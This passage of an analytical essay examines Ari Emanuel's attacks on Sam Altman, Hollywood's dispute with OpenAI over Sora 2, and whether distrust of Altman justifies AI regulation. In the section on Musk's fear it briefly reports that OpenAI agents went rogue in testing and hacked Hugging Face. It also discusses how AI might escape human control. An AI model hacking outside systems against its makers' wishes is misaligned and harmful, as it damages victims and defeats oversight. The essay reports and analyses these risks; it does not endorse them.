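OpenAI came closest to responding to Emanuel on 7 April 2026, about three weeks before the trial, when a lawyer for the company wrote to WME's chief legal officer. Semafor, which saw the letter, had already reported that WME was now sending out Toberoff's press releases, a job that a public relations firm used to do. According to Jones, the lawyer instructed WME to preserve its communications about OpenAI, explain what work it had done for Musk and his lawyers, and disclose whether it was working with Meta or other competitors of OpenAI.

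OpenAI asked about Meta because it believed Musk was coordinating attacks on it with Meta and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. The suspicion went back to the bid, which Musk had asked Zuckerberg to help with. Meta did not join the bid, and when OpenAI demanded documents in 2025, Meta told the court it had no evidence of coordination to give, Fortune (2025) reported. The letter to WME was part of a wider effort. A day earlier, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, had asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to investigate "improper and anti-competitive behavior" by Musk, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Calls for Investigation Into Musk by California, Delaware* (2026).

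OpenAI declined to comment on the letter, and neither WME nor a representative for Musk responded to Semafor. A source close to WME told Jones that Emanuel and Musk's relationship was informal but that "Ari is team Elon". No reply from WME or further action against it by OpenAI is publicly known.

The press releases are better evidence than the letter. They show that Emanuel's agency was helping one side of a lawsuit against Altman, but not whether anyone paid for the help or whether Emanuel arranged it himself. The letter was a demand from an opponent's lawyer, so it doesn't show that WME had done anything improper. OpenAI did not use it to dispute what Emanuel had said about Altman.

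### What AI could cost him and earn him

A talent agency takes a share of what its clients earn. If a studio can generate a scene without paying actors or writers, the agency loses its share, so Emanuel has a reason to want limits on AI video. The conflict came into the open in the autumn of 2025, when OpenAI launched Sora 2, a video generator with its own social media app, and WME withdrew all its clients from Sora 2.

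The talks between OpenAI and the agencies had gone badly. *How Sam Altman Played Hollywood* (Cho, 2025), a report for The Hollywood Reporter, said one major agency heard about the new app secondhand and contacted OpenAI. An executive at the agency said OpenAI's team had repeatedly promised an opt-in system, under which nobody could use clients' likenesses or work without permission. When the agencies then compared notes, some had heard that permission would be necessary for both likenesses and intellectual property, and others had heard the opposite. The executive called OpenAI "purposely misleading".

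This resembles Emanuel's complaint about Altman, and it comes from someone who took part in the talks. But Cho did not name the executive or the agency, which may not have been WME. The executive did not list Altman among the OpenAI staff who led the discussions. Confusion within OpenAI could also have produced the conflicting accounts.

Emanuel's other businesses could benefit from AI. He runs TKO, whose fights and wrestling shows draw live crowds, and in 2025 he and Mark Shapiro founded Mari, a live-events company, after raising about $2 billion. In the launch statement, which World Music Views printed, Emanuel said that hybrid work and AI would give people more time for such events. He told the All-In hosts that "the opposite bet on AI is not data centers" but live events. The podcast Invest Like the Best calls this his "anti-AI bet". The bet is that as AI makes digital content cheaper,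 people will value what they can only experience in person more.

The name is slightly misleading, because the bet pays off if AI succeeds. It depends on AI shortening the working week and filling screens with cheap video, while leaving people with enough money for tickets. Emanuel has staked a lot on this through his company Mari, which bought the Frieze art fairs for a reported $200 million or so. In August 2026, Mari agreed to buy ATG Entertainment, which has 70 venues in four countries, including seven Broadway theatres, according to TheWrap's *Ari Emanuel's Mari to Acquire Broadway and West End Theater Giant ATG* (2026).

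Emanuel's Aspen remarks are difficult to explain by his interest in either live events or talent representation. Someone promoting live events would have wanted the audience to look forward to the free time AI might bring, but Emanuel asked what society would be like "when there's no purpose". His call for guardrails fits his interest as an agent better, but the guardrails he described were general, and none of the quoted remarks concerned copyright, likenesses or actors' jobs. Musk's influence is easier to see in the remarks than a commercial motive.

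### What he has said since

By September 2025 Emanuel sounded much less afraid. He told All-In that Americans were already close to a four-day working week and would probably go down to three. *Like Bill Gates, this sports billionaire says a 3-day work week is* (Fore, 2025) compares this prediction with one by Gates. Emanuel also said "there are gonna be a lot of free time", according to a machine-made transcript. In Aspen he had worried about a world without purpose, but he now described something similar as a market. New York magazine, in an introduction reposted in La Vie Zine's *Ari Emanuel* (2026), went further and said he was "betting on a post-work utopia".

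Musk was again Emanuel's source. Emanuel mentioned the three-day week just after recalling a visit to Musk to see the humanoid robots Musk is developing. He repeated Musk's claim that one robot could do the work of five people, around the clock and with no personnel problems, and called it "an incredible argument". He also wanted to stage a UFC fight between two of the robots. Musk had frightened him about AI in one conversation and excited him about it in another. Emanuel, who told the hosts "I'm not smart enough to know enough about AI", doesn't seem to have tested either view independently.

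That admission is to his credit, but it weakens one part of the Aspen remarks. Emanuel had said there that he didn't believe anyone had shown that AI's benefits would outweigh its harms. Anyone can ask for evidence of this, but judging whether the AI companies have supplied it takes expertise, so his opinion on that question carries little weight.

Emanuel has remained loyal to Musk. In September 2026 he called Musk an "incredible human being" in an interview with David Remnick of The New Yorker, according to WNYC. He was more critical of Donald Trump, another powerful acquaintance, saying in the same interview that he was disappointed by Trump's self-enrichment as president.

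Emanuel's memoir, *Roll the Calls*, came out on 22 September 2026. The publisher's description, Penguin Random House's *Roll the Calls* (2026), mentions neither AI nor Altman, though the book itself may discuss them. One chapter lists people who are dead to him, and New York's interviewer thought it might be the angriest business memoir ever written. In *Ari Emanuel has written a memoir and no one is safe*, a review for The Forward, Klein (2026) found contempt in it for the producer Harvey Weinstein and for Jeffrey Katzenberg, a co-founder of DreamWorks. Because Emanuel insults people often, his use of "con man" is weaker evidence than the same words from someone who rarely insults anyone. Klein also quoted his claim that money isn't what gets him up at four in the morning, and suggested that he mainly wants to win. If that is right, a search for financial motives could miss a simpler one,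 that his friend Musk was in a fight.

Emanuel seems to have stopped calling for regulation in public. On Freakonomics Radio he proposed a new owner for OpenAI and a better price for the charity. On All-In he did not mention Altman or regulation, even though one of the hosts, David Sacks, was then the White House's adviser on AI. The hosts had asked him only how AI would affect his business, so his silence doesn't prove that he had changed his mind. He is not known to have later repeated his demand for rails, explained what they should be or withdrawn it.

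## Does distrust of Altman make a case for regulating AI?

Distrust of Altman is a good reason to prefer binding rules and outside checks to promises from OpenAI, but a weak reason to regulate AI in the first place. Altman himself accepts several better reasons for regulation. Emanuel's short answer at Aspen mixed together Musk's fear, a calculation that Emanuel thought nobody had done, and Altman's character. Each could support a demand for guardrails, but only with an assumption that Emanuel did not state.

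### Musk's fear

"If he's nervous, then we should be nervous" is a reasonable inference when the nervous person knows more than we do and has no reason to exaggerate. Musk is well informed, but he competes with OpenAI. He is also building a technology that he thinks could turn people into pets, which is odd. He may be less frightened than he sounds, or he may believe that others will build it anyway and trust himself more than them, in which case part of his fear is about who will be in charge.

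The best reply is that Musk was already warning about "summoning the demon" in 2014, nine years before he founded xAI, as Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* recalls. Alexander (2026) argues in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that AI company leaders in general were giving the same warnings before they had companies to promote. This is good evidence that Musk is sincere, though he could still be wrong.

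Emanuel could have cited people with less at stake. Alexander points to a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences, most of them academics without company ties. Over half put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent loss of power, at 10% or more, and 72% wanted safety research given higher priority. Knowing how to build AI doesn't make someone good at predicting its effect on civilisation, so the 10% shouldn't be taken too literally. But even if the researchers were ten times too pessimistic, a 1% chance would justify serious precautions.

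Altman has expressed the same worry. He signed a 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI, according to Platformer. In *Sam Altman's sobering siren*, a September 2026 interview with Axios, he said "we are just sailing in unknown waters" and that caution was "extremely warranted". OpenAI was then under scrutiny because a group of its AI agents had gone rogue during testing and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. If Musk's nervousness is evidence, then Altman's is too, so the appeal to authority supports caution about AI but gives no reason to distrust Altman in particular.

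### The dog and its owner

Musk's comparison with dogs assumes that AI will surpass people in ability by about as much as people surpass dogs, and that the more capable side will end up in charge. Both assumptions need more argument.

AI can become more capable without gaining control over people. A machine that only answers questions has little power over anyone, however clever its answers are. This objection was stronger in 2024, before AI agents were in wide use. The Hugging Face incident suggests that AI can act against its makers' wishes well before it becomes superintelligent, but hacking one company takes far less power than reducing humanity to the position of pets.

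The comparison also fails because dogs did not design their owners. People choose how to train an AI system and what it can connect to, so they have a chance to shape its behaviour that dogs never had. The comparison is too pessimistic in that respect, but it may be too optimistic about how a superintelligence would treat people. People are fond of dogs partly because they bred them to be good companions. A superintelligence might have no such fondness for people, and animals that people neither love nor need have often fared much worse than dogs.

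The comparison gives no probability or date. If it is sound, it best supports a ban on building superintelligence, at least until someone knows how to control it. Emanuel also said that "we need AI", which is consistent with such a ban only if he meant AI that stops short of superintelligence, and he did not say whether he did.

### The missing calculation

Emanuel complained that nobody had shown that AI's good outweighs its harm. That is not enough to justify regulation, because the good could still be greater even if nobody has shown it. He would also have to argue that developers should make their case before releasing a product, instead of leaving critics to prove harm afterwards.

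American law assigns the burden of proving safety differently for different products. A drug company must satisfy regulators that a new medicine is safe and effective before selling it, while carmakers certify their own compliance with federal standards. Most software needs no approval. The case for treating advanced AI more like medicine is that developers know the most about their systems and profit from them, and that the worst harms may be irreversible.

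One objection is that a developer could never complete the calculation Emanuel wanted. Nobody in 1990 could have proved that the internet's benefits would outweigh its harms. Waiting for proof could also do harm, for example by delaying a treatment that AI would have helped researchers find.

This rules out requiring proof that AI as a whole is good for society, but not a narrower requirement. A drug company has to show that a particular drug is acceptable, not that the pharmaceutical industry is good for society. Regulators could likewise require an AI developer to show, before releasing a powerful model, that the model won't give serious help to someone making a biological weapon and that the company can keep it under control. Evaluators could test those claims, though imperfectly.

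Altman thinks AI's benefits are worth some harm. At a Bloomberg conference in June 2023, he argued that they outweighed the downsides, the Miami Herald reported. He went further in an October 2026 interview with Politico, saying that "the world should accept some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits and "people having the agency". *AI Boss Makes Terrifying Proclamation* (Forster, 2026) reported that he would not give up the benefits and agency for a guarantee of no major hacks, scams or misuse, because he expected people to do "orders of magnitude more" good than bad. He made an exception for "really catastrophic risk", such as a serious loss of control to AI.

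Forster called the message chilling, but societies routinely accept some harm in exchange for benefits. Any country that allows cars accepts some road deaths. The problem is that Emanuel had asked for a calculation and Altman offered a prediction. A full calculation would include the benefits, the everyday harms, and the chance of a catastrophe multiplied by its severity. Altman's comparison leaves out the catastrophe. Even for the benefits and everyday harms, it matters whether he was counting good and bad acts or measuring their effects, since one attack on a hospital network could do more harm than a million well-written letters do good.

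His statement also doesn't address who bears the harm. Someone who loses their savings to an AI scam isn't made whole by other people's higher productivity. Altman could reply that wide access to AI spreads the gains, and that tight control would take choices away from ordinary people. That is a fair argument against banning AI, but not against requiring companies to compensate victims or take reasonable steps to prevent scams.

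Emanuel and Altman agree in principle about the danger that most frightened Emanuel. Altman said he would not accept a serious loss of control, and being the dog to an AI would be one. They could still disagree about who should decide whether a particular model carries that risk. If the company that built the model decides alone, the public has to rely on its judgement in the cases where a mistake would be worst.

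Altman contrasted his "lighter-touch" approach with having a single lab hold the technology and hand out the benefits, which he called "a completely unacceptable trade-off". But few proposals for regulation would do that. Altman was describing his differences with Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman tells Politico the world “should accept some harm from AI”*, reports that an Anthropic spokesperson answered that the company's proposed rules would cover only the most advanced models. OpenAI itself has endorsed stricter state safety laws and a bipartisan House proposal to place outside safety evaluators inside the top AI companies, according to Slashdot's *Sam Altman* (2026), which quotes Politico's report.

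### Altman's character

Distrust of Altman does not by itself make a case for regulating AI, although the remark "I don't know why we would trust these people" sounds like one. If the problem is that Altman is a con man, the obvious remedy is to replace him as chief executive. His dishonesty would be no reason to regulate Google, and an honest successor would not make OpenAI's models safe.

Altman himself made a better argument a year before Emanuel spoke. He appeared at the Bloomberg Tech Summit in San Francisco on 22 June 2023 (Robison, 2023), where the journalist Emily Chang asked why people should trust him. "You shouldn't," he replied, according to Analytics India Magazine. Fast Company Middle East quotes him as continuing, "No one person should be trusted here." He added that he had no shares with extra voting power and that the board could fire him, which he thought was important.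 He also said that the governance of the technology belonged to humanity as a whole.

Altman argued that AI was too powerful for anyone's good behaviour to be enough, which is a reason for oversight even if he is completely honest. Hetzner's paraphrase, that people should not trust an AI company or chief executive without evidence, makes this sound milder than it was, because it implies that Altman could earn trust by behaving well.

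The oversight Altman pointed to did not hold up. The board fired him five months later, but he soon returned. At Davos in January 2024, he looked back on his earlier remark and said, "The board did that" (Fortune, 2024). He had also told Chang that the board should eventually be "democratised to include all of humanity", but the public still has no vote on who sits on it.

In September 2025 Altman told the broadcaster Tucker Carlson that he and the board have the final say on ChatGPT's rules of behaviour. "The person you should hold accountable is me," he said, according to Fortune (2025). But people can hold him accountable only if they can impose a consequence. Customers can leave and directors can try again to remove him, but someone harmed by another person's use of ChatGPT can do neither and has to rely on the law. Altman seems to accept a large role for government. In Katie Couric Media's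 *Inside Sam Altman’s Revealing New Interview*, his interviewer reported that Altman strongly believes governments should be more powerful than AI companies.

Aronoff (2026), in *Sam Altman's Personal Feelings About AI Are a Huge Distraction*, argues that talk about tech executives' opinions and moral character is useful to them because it replaces talk of regulating their companies. Jacobin's *The Hollow Crown of ChatGPT's Head Honcho* (2026) similarly argues that the AI industry will demand scale and speed whoever leads it. Emanuel's remarks partly support Aronoff's argument, because he asked for guardrails and called Altman a con man in the same answer, and the insult made the headlines.

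But Aronoff's argument goes too far if it means that character is irrelevant. When rules are voluntary, the public depends on executives to keep their word. Even a binding rule can fail if regulators learn about a company's safety tests only from the company. Helen Toner's claim that Altman gave the board inaccurate information about safety processes is therefore relevant to how regulators should check on OpenAI. If she is right, regulators should want access for independent auditors and legal protection for whistleblowers, as well as reports signed by the chief executive.

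Distrust can also count against regulation. Emanuel conceded that government's record was poor, and politicians have their own interests. Many people worry that large companies will shape the rules to keep out smaller ones. Alexander argues that safety warnings are not a plot to do this, but well-meant rules could have the same effect. Relying on a politician's character instead of an executive's wouldn't help either. Forster reported that President Trump had called for only one AI guardrail, a "STRONG AND SMART" president. Courts, published test results and elections are better safeguards because they don't require the public to find one trustworthy person.

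### The guardrails that exist

The case for regulating AI doesn't depend on whether Altman can be trusted. Advanced AI could seriously harm people who never chose to use it. Competing companies have reason to spend too little on preventing that harm because they would bear only part of it, and outsiders can't judge the danger without access to the systems. Critics can still argue that a particular rule would cost too much, fail to work or merely push development abroad, but those objections don't depend on Altman's character either.

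Emanuel proposed no specific rule, so he did not enter those disputes. His reasons suggest different rules, any of which a government could adopt without the others. Fear of becoming the dog suggests a limit on how capable AI may become, the missing calculation suggests tests before release, and distrust of executives suggests outside audits.

In late 2026 the binding American rules on AI safety come mainly from the states. California's law on advanced AI, which took effect in January, requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The main federal safeguard is voluntary. On 29 September, Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord that commits the companies to internal controls, an independent external auditor and a board committee to review the results (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech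 firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Stronger federal rules are only proposals. A Senate draft would create a duty of care for AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, but it would also override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). A House draft would override state laws for three years (Roll Call, 2026, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*). Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive November's midterm elections, though she thinks a federal standard is possible.

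The September accord provides for outside auditors, which is close to what Emanuel asked for, but it also relies on the word of the people he said he did not trust, which is what he objected to. Trump called it "morally binding", which means no court can enforce it. Musk signed it for xAI and Brockman for OpenAI. Its text says it may make sense to turn its steps into law "over time". Altman called it "much better than nothing" and said more would be needed (Stan, 2026, *Sam Altman says the Trump AI accord is a start*).
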